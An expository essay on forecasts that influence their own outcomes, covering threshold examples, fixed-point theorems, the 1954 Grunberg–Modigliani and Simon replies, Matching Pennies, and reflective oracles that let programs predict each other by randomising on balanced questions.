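# Randomised forecasts when the forecast influences the outcome

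## Why a published forecast can have no correct value

Some forecasts change the events they describe. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Researchers call this influence performativity. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that performativity made it impossible to forecast the economy using theory and statistics, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. His conclusion was too strong, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction. But in some situations, every number the forecaster could publish would turn out wrong.

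### The threshold example

Suppose a forecaster publishes a number p between 0 and 1 as the probability that a bridge will jam tomorrow morning. If p is at most 1/2, all the commuters drive and the bridge jams. If p is above 1/2, they all stay away and the bridge stays clear. The outcome is certain once p is published, so only 0 or 1 could be exactly right. But publishing 0 causes a jam and publishing 1 prevents one, so no value of p is correct, even if the forecaster knows exactly how commuters will respond.

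The abstract version of this example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which brought performativity into the theory of machine learning. That paper assigns the tie at exactly 1/2 to the outcome 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) assigns it to 1, as the bridge story does. No correct forecast exists under either choice.

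A forecaster who refits to the latest outcome does not improve with experience. After announcing 0, they observe a jam and announce 1 the next day. The bridge is then clear, so they return to 0. The forecasts alternate this way forever, each matching the previous day's outcome but having the largest possible error for the day it predicts.

The commuters' rule is a response function, R(p), which gives the outcome, or its probability, for each forecast p that the forecaster might announce. A fixed point, or self-consistent forecast, is a value of p for which R(p) = p, so the forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it. On a graph of R(p) against p, fixed points lie where the curve meets the diagonal.

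A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes it more accurate than it would have been had the forecaster kept quiet, and self-defeating if announcing it makes it less accurate. If the bridge would jam with probability q when nobody publishes a forecast, announcing p is self-fulfilling when R(p) is closer to p than q is, and self-defeating when R(p) is further away. This usage is a little wider than that of the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. His example was a run on a bank, as Biggs (2009) describes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*.

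A correct forecast can exist even when forecasts are self-defeating. If commuters respond gradually, so that R(p) = 1 − p, higher forecasts still reduce traffic and lower ones still increase it, but a forecast of 1/2 produces a jam with probability 1/2 and is therefore correct. A forecaster who starts at 0 and refits each time to the latest jam rate would still cycle between 0 and 1, so endless cycling does not prove that no fixed point exists. The threshold example has no fixed point because the response jumps.

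Jumps arise wherever someone turns a forecast into a yes-or-no decision. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. Suppose a student has a 0.8 probability of graduating with help and 0.6 without it, and the school helps students whose forecast is 0.7 or lower. Any forecast up to 0.7 then makes the true probability 0.8, and any higher forecast makes it 0.6. Again no forecast is correct, although this time the outcome itself remains uncertain.

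### Where chance can enter

Chance can enter a forecasting problem at four points.

- The outcome may be random. The student who gets help graduates with probability 0.8, and nobody can say in advance whether this one will.
- The announcement may be random. The forecaster draws it by lot from several candidates with stated odds, say 0.5 or 0.51 with equal chances. This is a randomised forecast.
- The choice of model may be random. A school district keeps several predictive models, draws one, and uses it to score its students. The lot falls on the whole rule that turns a student's record into a number.
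- Whether anyone uses the forecast may be random. A hospital computes a risk score for every patient, and a coin toss settles whether the doctor sees it.

A probabilistic forecast publishes a single number, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain, whereas a randomised forecast uses a lottery to choose what to publish. A weather bureau could randomise by announcing "rain" three times in ten and "no rain" otherwise, and its audience would then react to whichever flat statement it read. In the threshold example, a forecaster who hedges by announcing "a 50 per cent chance of a jam" has still published a single number, p = 1/2. Commuters respond to that number by driving, and the bridge jams with certainty.

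### Matching Pennies

A similar obstacle arises in game theory with Matching Pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins Odd's coin if the two match, and otherwise Odd wins Even's. The table gives Even's gain, and Odd's gain is its negative.

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even plays tails | −1 | +1 |

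In each of the four cells the loser would have done better by switching, so no pair of definite choices is stable. The players can instead use mixed strategies, choosing among actions with set probabilities. If Odd plays heads with probability q, Even expects to gain 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. At any q other than 1/2, Even has a definite best reply, and Odd would then want to change. At q = 1/2, Even is indifferent between heads and tails. The same calculation applies to Odd, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

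Such a resting point is called a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise over their actions.

Forecasting closely resembles Matching Pennies, since the forecaster wants to match the outcome and the commuters' reaction produces a mismatch. But in Matching Pennies the coins stay hidden until both players have chosen, whereas commuters read the forecast before they decide whether to drive. A player who must show their coin first always loses, however they picked it. So in the threshold example, choosing the forecast at random cannot make the individual announcement come true, and anything this achieves must concern the overall distribution of announcements and outcomes.

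Theorists also disagree about what a mixed strategy is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), some think players actually leave their choice to a randomising device, while others think the probabilities describe opponents' uncertainty about that choice. A randomised forecast requires the first interpretation, because the forecaster actually picks the forecast at random.

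### Filling the gap in the graph

Two fixed-point theorems explain why lotteries help. Brouwer's theorem concerns a region that is bounded, includes its edge, and is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a continuous rule sends every point of such a region to a point in the same region, the rule sends at least one point to itself. For a single number between 0 and 1, this is true because a curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil, has to meet the diagonal, where the output equals the input. A continuous response function therefore always has a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used this result in 1954 to argue that public predictions can come true.

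The graph of the threshold example can't be drawn without lifting the pencil. It runs along the top of the square, at height 1, until p reaches 1/2, then jumps to height 0 and continues along the bottom. The diagonal passes through the gap without meeting the graph.

Kakutani's theorem covers rules that assign each point a set of points instead of a single point. If each set is non-empty and convex, and the graph is closed, meaning that it contains every point it approaches, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. The theorem applies to the threshold example if we replace the response at 1/2 with the set of all values from 0 to 1 and leave the response unchanged everywhere else. The graph then has a vertical segment joining its two pieces, and the diagonal crosses that segment at height 1/2.

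Each point on the vertical segment is the probability of a jam when the forecaster chooses between two numbers by lottery. The forecaster announces 1/2 with probability w, and otherwise announces a number slightly above 1/2. Commuters drive after the lower number and stay at home after the higher one, so the bridge jams with probability w, which can take any value from 0 to 1. At w = 1/2 the bridge jams half the time, and both possible forecasts are very close to that frequency. In the school example, an even lottery between 0.7 and a number just above it gives a graduation rate of 0.7, halfway between 0.8 and 0.6.

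The lottery is needed to satisfy the convexity condition. If the response at 1/2 could only be 0 or 1, the graph would be closed but would still miss the diagonal. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists, and it relies on the same property, since a mixture of two best replies is itself a best reply. In Matching Pennies, Even's best reply is tails when q is below 1/2, heads when q is above 1/2, and any mixture when q is 1/2, so its graph has the same kind of vertical segment. Nash's 1951 proof instead applies Brouwer's theorem to a continuous adjustment that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would beat their current mixture, and shows that only an equilibrium is left unchanged.

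The candidate forecasts have to be at the jump. A lottery that announces 0 or 1 with equal odds also has an average announcement of 1/2 and a jam half the time, but each of its announcements is as wrong as it could be. The repair also relies on commuters reacting to the number drawn. If they learned only the odds and reacted to the average announcement, the lottery would act as a single forecast and the gap would return. Farina and Perdomo similarly assume that students respond to the prediction the drawn model makes about them, not to the mixture it came from.

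### The least bad forecast

A forecaster with no correct number to publish might settle for the least inaccurate one. Measuring inaccuracy takes a scoring rule, which pays or charges the forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. A proper scoring rule is one under which honest reporting is best when reports cannot affect outcomes. Squared loss, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, is a standard case. If the event has probability q whatever anyone announces, a forecast of p has expected loss

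q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is outside the forecaster's control, and the rest is smallest at p = q. Once the forecast influences the event, R(p) takes the place of q, and the expected loss becomes

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

The forecaster now controls both terms. They can lower the loss by being accurate or by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1, which makes the event easier to predict. A proper loss therefore does not guarantee honest forecasts.

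Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for models whose use changes the data. Let L(p, r) be the expected loss of model p on the data that arise when someone deploys model r.

- A model s is performatively stable if L(s, s) ≤ L(p, s) for every p. It is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so refitting returns the same model.
- A model o is performatively optimal if L(o, o) ≤ L(p, p) for every p. It has the lowest loss once its influence on the data counts.

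When the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, R(r) is the best fit to the data that result from announcing r. A forecast r is therefore stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning R(r) = r. The figures for the threshold example follow.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared loss | Best fit to that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 9/16 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
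| 3/4 | 0 | 9/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last columns differ in every row, and they would also differ for any forecast between those listed, so no forecast is stable. There is still an optimal forecast, p = 1/2, even though announcing it guarantees a jam. For p up to 1/2, the loss is (1 − p)², which falls to 1/4 at p = 1/2. For p above 1/2, the loss is p², which exceeds 1/4.

The two standards can also give different forecasts when a stable forecast exists. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version of the example, there are two kinds of toss. After a forecast of p, the first kind comes up heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5). The second kind is the same with heads and tails exchanged. For the first kind, the stable forecast is 0.75, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time after it. The optimal forecast is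 about 0.83, but heads then comes up only about 77 per cent of the time. Exaggerating the forecast makes it less accurate but also makes the coin more predictable, and the expected loss falls from 0.1875 to about 0.183.

Stability is much the easier of the two to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can collect data under the current model and see whether another model fits them better, but those data do not in general show how the other model would perform once deployed. On the bridge, this check is misleading, because a forecaster who announces 1/2 every day sees a jam every day. A forecast of 1 therefore seems better on the record, but publishing it would quadruple the loss.

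A lottery cannot reduce the expected loss below 1/4, because its expected loss is an average of the losses of the forecasts it draws from. But the even lottery at the jump produces jams half the time, and no single forecast has a lower expected loss on those outcomes than a forecast of 1/2. The forecaster therefore has almost no reason to revise. Farina and Perdomo require this property of a stable mixture, which is a lottery over models that no single model would have beaten on the data the lottery produces.

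## The case that randomness is unnecessary: continuous responses

In his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), Morgenstern claimed that published economic forecasts defeat themselves. The Harvard Economic Service was then publishing curves meant to show regular patterns in business activity. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such patterns, but he also argued that even a perfect model's forecasts would fail, because people who accepted a forecast would act on it and make it false. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Dover, Holmes should choose Canterbury, but if Moriarty has worked that out, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends. A forecaster who corrects for the public's reaction faces the same regress, because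 the corrected forecast provokes a new reaction.

The regress shows that one way of searching for a correct forecast may never end, but a correct forecast may still exist. The replies of 1954 rely on this distinction.

### The replies of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which the public never hears, from public ones. Suppose the harvest price of wheat will be 300 dollars a tonne minus half the price growers expect when they plant, because they plant more when they expect a higher price. Without a public forecast, growers expect 240, so the price will be 180. An economist can correctly predict 180 in private, but if growers read and believe that figure, they plant less and the price will be 210. Publishing 210 would lead to a price of 195, but publishing 200 would lead to a price of 200, so that forecast would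 be correct.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the predicted quantity has finite upper and lower limits and the response is continuous. They assumed that correct private prediction is possible, and argued that anyone who can predict privately already knows how people form expectations and act on them, and so can also work out how people will react to an announcement. They concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private prediction (quoted in Rochberg 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*). They also thought that the theorem's conditions normally hold in practice, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem itself.

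Simon's paper of the same year dealt with election polls. A poll may draw some voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) and others to the trailing one (an underdog effect), so publishing it can make it wrong in either direction. Simon applies the pencil-and-square reasoning behind Brouwer's theorem to votes.

On a square graph, the horizontal axis shows the share of the vote that a poll forecasts for one of two candidates, and the vertical axis shows the share the candidate receives after the poll appears. A curve shows the result of each possible forecast, and the diagonal marks where forecast and result are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the candidate cannot receive less than 0 after a forecast of 0, and ends on or below it, because they cannot receive more than 1 after a forecast of 1. If a small change in the forecast always makes only a small change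 in the vote, the curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal at some forecast, which then comes true.

Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote without a poll, and an underdog effect costs them 0.4 points for every point by which a poll puts them above 50. Publishing 60 per cent gives them 56, but publishing about 57.1 gives them a result that matches the forecast. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, publishing 60 gives them 64, and the correct forecast is about 66.7. The argument works whichever way voters react to the poll, and however strongly, as long as the curve has no jumps.

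### How a crowd smooths the response

The threshold example has a jump because all the commuters change their minds at the same forecast. Suppose instead that each commuter stays at home when the forecast exceeds a personal threshold, that these thresholds range evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and that the forecaster predicts the share of commuters who will drive. Everyone drives after a forecast of 0.3 or less, and nobody does after one above 0.7. In between, the share who drive is

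R(p) = (0.7 − p)/0.4.

This is a straight line with a slope of −2.5, and it crosses the diagonal at 0.5. A forecast that half the commuters will drive is therefore correct, and the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. Each commuter still switches abruptly, but different commuters switch at different forecasts. In the original example, the forecaster caused jams on half the days by drawing at random between 1/2 and a slightly higher number. Here, the differences among commuters lead half of them to drive in response to a single forecast.

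Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, builds a model from crowds of this kind, in which each person has their own tipping point. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors deciding whether to empty their accounts.

Even if the share of commuters who drive changes gradually with the forecast, the probability of a yes-or-no event can still jump. If the bridge jams exactly when more than half the commuters drive, a forecast below 0.5 guarantees a jam and a forecast of 0.5 or more prevents one, so no single forecast is correct. The probability of a jam changes gradually only if something else is uncertain, such as how much traffic the bridge can carry that morning. If its capacity is equally likely to be any share of the commuters from none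 to all, the probability of a jam equals the share who drive, and 0.5 is correct again. Palacio-Vera assumes a proportional link like this one. Similarly, in an election, the response to a forecast of a candidate's vote share may be continuous when the response to a forecast of who wins is not.

### A correct forecast that corrections miss

A fixed point may exist even though repeated correction leads away from it. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.51, close to the fixed point at 0.5, and each day announces the share who drove the day before. The forecasts run 0.51, 0.475, 0.563, 0.344, 0.891, and then alternate between 0 and 1. Until the forecasts reach those limits, the slope of −2.5 puts each one on the opposite side of 0.5 from the last and two and a half times as far away.

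Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem concerns whether a correct forecast exists. A forecaster who knows the response function can solve for that forecast directly, without publishing a wrong number first. The philosopher Roger Buck described the theorem as a series of corrections that catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this a tempting mistake.

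For repeated corrections to converge to a fixed point from nearby, the slope there should be less than 1 in absolute value. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general result for predictive models, that refitting converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. For a single forecast under squared loss, their condition requires the slope of the response to be below 1 in absolute value everywhere. This condition is easier to meet when some people ignore the forecast. If only a third of the commuters read it, and half of the others drive regardless, the slope at 0.5 shrinks to about −0.83 and the corrections converge.

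A forecaster can also move only a fraction a of the way from the last forecast to the last outcome. On the bridge, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 3.5a, so the forecasts converge if a is below 4/7. With a = 1/4, a forecast of 0.51 becomes 0.50125 after one step. Palacio-Vera finds the same pattern when the crowd, rather than the forecaster, makes the correction. A population of hermits swings back and forth forever if they fully adjust their expectations to the last outcome, but settles down if they adjust only partially.

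The more closely the thresholds bunch together, the more cautious the forecaster has to be. If they run only from 0.49 to 0.51, the slope is −50 and a must be below about 0.04. The correct forecast is still 0.5, but small errors now have large effects, so announcing 0.505 would bring out only a quarter of the commuters. If all the thresholds coincide, no value of a is safe, because the corrections have nothing to converge to except the point where the response jumps.

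### Whole voters, round numbers and benchmarks

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon had used continuous quantities even though voters come only in whole numbers. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, illustrates the point with a town of ten voters and two candidates. A candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it can't vary continuously, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Øfsti and Østerberg, also in 1982, added that voters see polls as round numbers, so the response has steps even if the electorate is very large.

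The physicist John Barrow repeated the objection about discrete choices in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998) that Simon had set out only to show that a poll can logically be both public and accurate. Barrow answered in a letter that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Aubert and Barrow are right about the theorem as stated, but the restriction to whole numbers of voters causes little error by itself. If the response changes in steps of one voter, some forecast will be within one voter's share of the outcome it produces. That share is ten percentage points in Harel's town and negligible in a national election. The forecaster can also predict the expected share. If each voter's probability of supporting a candidate varies smoothly with the poll, so does the expected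 share, even among ten people.

Rounding causes larger errors where the response is steep. On the bridge with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, rounding the forecast to a whole percentage leaves an error of at most 1.75 percentage points. If the thresholds lay in a band only four percentage points wide, the error could reach 13 points.

The more serious difficulty is that people may share a threshold. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, noted that shopkeepers price goods at $39.99 instead of $40 because they believe many customers resist the higher figure. If they are right, sales drop suddenly at $40 and perhaps again at $50. Henshel suggested that the theorem, though logically sound, might not apply to any real case.

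Continuity is sufficient for a correct forecast to exist, but not necessary. Suppose a fifth of the commuters have a threshold of exactly 0.4 and the rest have thresholds spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The response drops from 0.8 to 0.6 just after 0.4, but a forecast of about 0.467 is still correct. If the shared threshold is 0.5 instead, the response drops from 0.6 to 0.4 just after 0.5. It is then above the forecast up to 0.5 and below it afterwards, so no forecast is correct, and the best one is wrong by ten percentage points.

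Upward jumps never remove every fixed point. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot take it from above the diagonal to below it. A bandwagon effect therefore always leaves at least one correct forecast, even if voters react abruptly. Henshel's argument matters for self-defeating forecasts, where a popular benchmark happens to lie near the forecast that would otherwise have come true.

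### Hostile and inventive audiences

Grunberg and Modigliani recognised one exception to their result. If people want to falsify the forecast, the forecaster is playing Matching Pennies but has to reveal their choice first, so no public prediction can be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani did not think such cases important in practice, but Harel thinks they dismissed them too quickly. Harel imagines wheat growers who deliberately produce less than a ministry's economist has predicted, at some cost to themselves. They want the minister to lose faith in the economist and raise a controlled price. Harel suggests that some of the shortages that follow price caps may arise this way, but admits that this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide what they were doing.

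Harel's other case is an audience that responds with something new. A physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth and that no existing technology can stop it, and the announcement prompts an engineer to invent one that does. Nobody could have written down the response function beforehand. But inventions also make unpublished predictions wrong, so this case is mostly an objection to the assumption that private predictions can be correct, which the theorem was never meant to defend.

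### Jordan's result

John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in 1961 when he developed the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's expectations agree with the predictions of the economist's model. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that Modigliani and Simon both disliked the theory. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) returned to the question of whether a public prediction can be correct, using a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

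A simple case from the theory of rational expectations shows how smooth behaviour can lead to such a failure. An economy may be in one of two states, and the forecaster can see only today's price. If traders believe a forecast that distinguishes the states, their trading makes the price the same in both, and the forecaster can no longer tell which state has occurred. If the forecast treats the states alike, the prices differ, and the forecaster is ignoring information that would improve the forecast. Every trader may respond gradually to a change in beliefs, but the information in the price jumps, because even a tiny difference between the two prices identifies the state.

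A defender of the 1954 position could reply that random disturbances in the price would make a tiny difference hard to detect, which can make the response gradual again. They could also reply that the forecaster could use less data, as Jordan's exception allows, but the forecaster would then give up accuracy to obtain consistency. Neither reply shows that the conditions for correct public forecasts are normally met.

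### What continuity leaves open

Variety among readers cannot smooth the response when there is only one reader. A school district that applies one cutoff to every student is a single reader, however much the students differ, and researchers have observed jumps at such cutoffs.

A continuous response may have several fixed points. Suppose a bandwagon effect gives a candidate 20 per cent of the vote after any poll that puts them at 40 per cent or lower, and 80 per cent after any poll that puts them at 60 or higher, with their share rising in a straight line between those points. Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent are all correct, so whoever publishes the poll can decide the election by choosing among correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera's trackers are a more extreme case. If all the depositors at a bank fully believe a forecast of how many will keep their money there, any forecast comes true.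 Continuity guarantees that at least one correct forecast exists, but it provides no reason to choose one over another when there are several.

The forecaster also has to find a fixed point. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing the whole response, including how much people will believe the announcement. Suppose again that only a third of the commuters read the forecast, but that 80 per cent of the others drive regardless. The correct forecast is now about 0.61. A forecaster who thinks that everyone is listening will announce 0.5, and 70 per cent of the commuters will drive.

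Trial and error can replace some of this knowledge. The forecaster publishes 0.5 and observes the outcome. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, there is a correct forecast above 0.5, and if it is lower, there is one below. Halving the remaining range each time narrows it to less than a thousandth after ten announcements, however steep the response. But nearly all of those announcements will be wrong, and the method only works if the public keeps reacting to them in the same way. Halving no longer works for a hundred roads whose traffic depends on all hundred forecasts, and in the worst case the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of roads. Forecasters who only need to be accurate over many rounds can use methods that take much less work.

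## Randomising the answers to balanced questions: reflective oracles

The commuters on the bridge react to a forecast by a fixed rule and make no forecasts of their own. Two computer programs, however, might each try to predict the other and act on the prediction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) showed that such programs can predict each other consistently if they share a device that answers at random when a question is exactly balanced.

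### Why programs cannot predict each other

Suppose a program P is meant to read the code of any other program and correctly predict whether it will return 1 or 0. We can write a program D that runs P on D's own code and returns the opposite of the prediction. (A standard technique, quining, lets a program contain its own code.) P then either makes a wrong prediction about D or never finishes. The argument sets no limit on how long P may run, so a faster computer would not help.

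One program can predict another by running it, but if both programs in a game of Matching Pennies try this, Even's program simulates Odd's, which simulates Even's, and so on, and neither ever reaches a move. The game theorist Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it does not also have to play against them.

To study problems that no program can solve, theorists often imagine an oracle, a device that supplies the answers. A halting oracle, for example, reveals whether an ordinary program will ever stop. With this oracle, a program can predict any ordinary program. But it cannot predict every program that uses the same oracle, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained, because the other program could use the oracle to find out the prediction and then do the opposite. With a stronger oracle, a program could predict every program that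 uses the halting oracle, but not every program that uses the stronger one. This hierarchy can describe a strong player who predicts a weaker one, but not two equally strong players who predict each other.

### The definition and the liar machine

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. The programs may flip coins, so each returns 1 with some probability. Each question is whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than a fraction p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let q be the probability that M returns 1 when it runs with this oracle. For every M that halts with an output of 0 or 1, Fallenstein and colleagues require the following:

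- If q > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If q < p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.
- If q = p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

Each answer uses fresh randomness, even when two programs ask the same question. An answer of 1 implies only that q is at least p, and an answer of 0 only that q is at most p, so both answers are true when q = p. If the oracle's permitted probabilities of answering 1 are plotted against q, the graph has a vertical segment at q = p, like the one that fills the gap in the threshold example.

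The liar machine, L, queries the oracle about whether L returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, L returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then x = 1, and L would never return 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then x = 0, and L would always return 1, which is again a contradiction.
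- If 1 − x = 1/2, the question is balanced and the oracle may use any odds, including the required x = 1/2.

Even odds are therefore the only consistent odds. L is the threshold example written as a program, since it returns 1 when the oracle answers that L's probability of returning 1 is at most 1/2, and 0 when the oracle answers that this probability is at least 1/2.

Another program could ask the question twice to check whether the answers are random. Suppose it returns 0 if both answers are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning, this must equal 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability √½, or about 0.71. The oracle's probability of answering 1 therefore depends on how the program uses the answers.

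A program can also use the oracle to get a numerical forecast. The first question is whether the probability is above 1/2, the second is whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. If a program forecasts itself and then reacts as the commuters do, the first question is balanced. The forecast is then equally likely to be just below or just above 1/2, which is the lottery at the jump that balanced the bridge.

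As in the bridge example, only the probabilities are consistent. Whenever the oracle answers 1, that run of L is certain to return 0. The answer is still true of L's probability before the oracle draws, and of any other run of L.

### Why such an oracle exists

The liar machine involves one question, but a reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many at once, and the answers depend on one another. Fallenstein and colleagues treat an entire oracle as one point in a very large space to prove that this is possible.

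A table can list the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question (M, p), along with an estimate of the probability that each program M returns 1. All entries lie between 0 and 1, so the set of possible tables is convex. The set is also compact, which is the infinite-dimensional counterpart of being bounded and including its edge. A rule then determines which revised tables are acceptable, given the current one.

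- The revised odds for (M, p) are 1 if the current estimate for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any odds are acceptable.
- The revised estimate for M comes from looking one step ahead in its run. If M is about to halt, the estimate is its output. If M is about to flip a coin, the estimate is the average of the current estimates for the two programs that could result, counting a program with different memory contents as a different program. If M is about to ask the oracle a question, the estimate is a similar average, weighted by the current odds for that question.

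As in the threshold example, the freedom at ties gives the rule a closed graph and convex sets of acceptable tables, as Kakutani's theorem requires. Ky Fan's extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions then guarantees a table that is an acceptable revision of itself. Following each program's run step by step shows that the estimates in this table are correct for every program that halts, so the table's odds define a reflective oracle.

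For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof that turns the questions into a game. The set must be closed, meaning that the programs only ask questions in the set, and there must be a limit on how many they ask. Each question becomes a player who picks 0 or 1. Picking 0 gives the player a utility of p, and picking 1 gives an expected utility equal to the probability that M returns 1. The player therefore prefers whichever answer is correct and is indifferent at a tie.

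For the liar machine, the payoff from picking 1 should depend on the player's own probability of picking 1, which an ordinary game does not allow. Fallenstein and colleagues add a second player to copy the first, and a third who plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy to keep the copy's probability equal to the first player's. If the copy picks 1 with probability x, the first player gets 1/2 for picking 0 and 1 − x for picking 1, and the only equilibrium is x = 1/2. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore compute a small reflective oracle.

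### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. A program W(a) simulates what happens if the agent takes action a, and a function u scores the result between 0 and 1. The agent cannot safely estimate its prospects by running W many times, because W may contain other agents that are trying to simulate this one. It instead refers to a program E, which runs both W(0) and W(1) and then returns 1 with probability

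(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

The probability that E returns 1, averaged over everything that might happen, is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected score. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0. Suppose action 0 earns 20 dollars, which scores 1, and action 1 earns 15 dollars, which scores 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0, earning 20 dollars.

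The agent never runs E. It queries the oracle once and stops, so other programs can simulate it without running forever. With more than two actions, it compares each new action with the best one so far. At a tie, the oracle may choose at random, which doesn't make the agent worse off because both actions are equally good.

If several such agents play a game, each agent's E contains the other agents' programs. For each agent, the oracle picks the better action with certainty if there is one, and randomises only when both are equally good. The agents therefore give positive probability only to best replies, so their probabilities always form a Nash equilibrium.

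Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. This oracle answers the agents' questions with the same odds as the equilibrium, which satisfy the definition because equilibrium players randomise only between equally good actions. The existence proof still works if some entries of the table are fixed in advance, so it can fill in the answers to all the other questions.

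In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If Odd plays heads with probability q, Even wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so the formula for E gives q. If Even plays heads with probability e, the formula for Odd's version of E gives 1 − e. So Even plays heads if q is above 1/2, and Odd plays heads if e is below 1/2. Together they form a two-part liar machine, because Even copies Odd's more likely action while Odd does the opposite of Even's. The only consistent probabilities are e = q = 1/2.

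All the randomness in the agents' play comes from the oracle. Each agent can learn from the oracle that the other plays heads half the time, but not what the other is about to play, because the oracle makes a fresh draw for every question. Commuters, by contrast, see the number that the forecaster has drawn.

### Many oracles for the same programs

Several oracles often satisfy the definition. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then return the oracle's answer. The oracle remains consistent whether it always answers 1, always answers 0, or gives each answer half the time.

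The choice of oracle can matter a great deal. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters pursues either a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both pursue it, but a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunters pursue the stag, both pursue hares, or each pursues the stag with probability 3/4. They earn 4 each in the first equilibrium and an average of 3 each in the others. A reflective oracle exists for each equilibrium, and the hunters' programs are identical in all three cases. Whoever supplies the oracle therefore decides which equilibrium the hunters play, just as a pollster can decide an election by choosing among several correct forecasts.

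Requiring Pareto optimality can narrow the choice further. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. The post *cooperative oracles introduction* describes a reflective oracle that uses roughly this test to choose among fixed points. In the stag hunt, this favours hunting the stag. The comparison includes only programs that refer to each other, so if a third program would gain from a conflict between two others that never refer to it, its payoff doesn't affect the choice.

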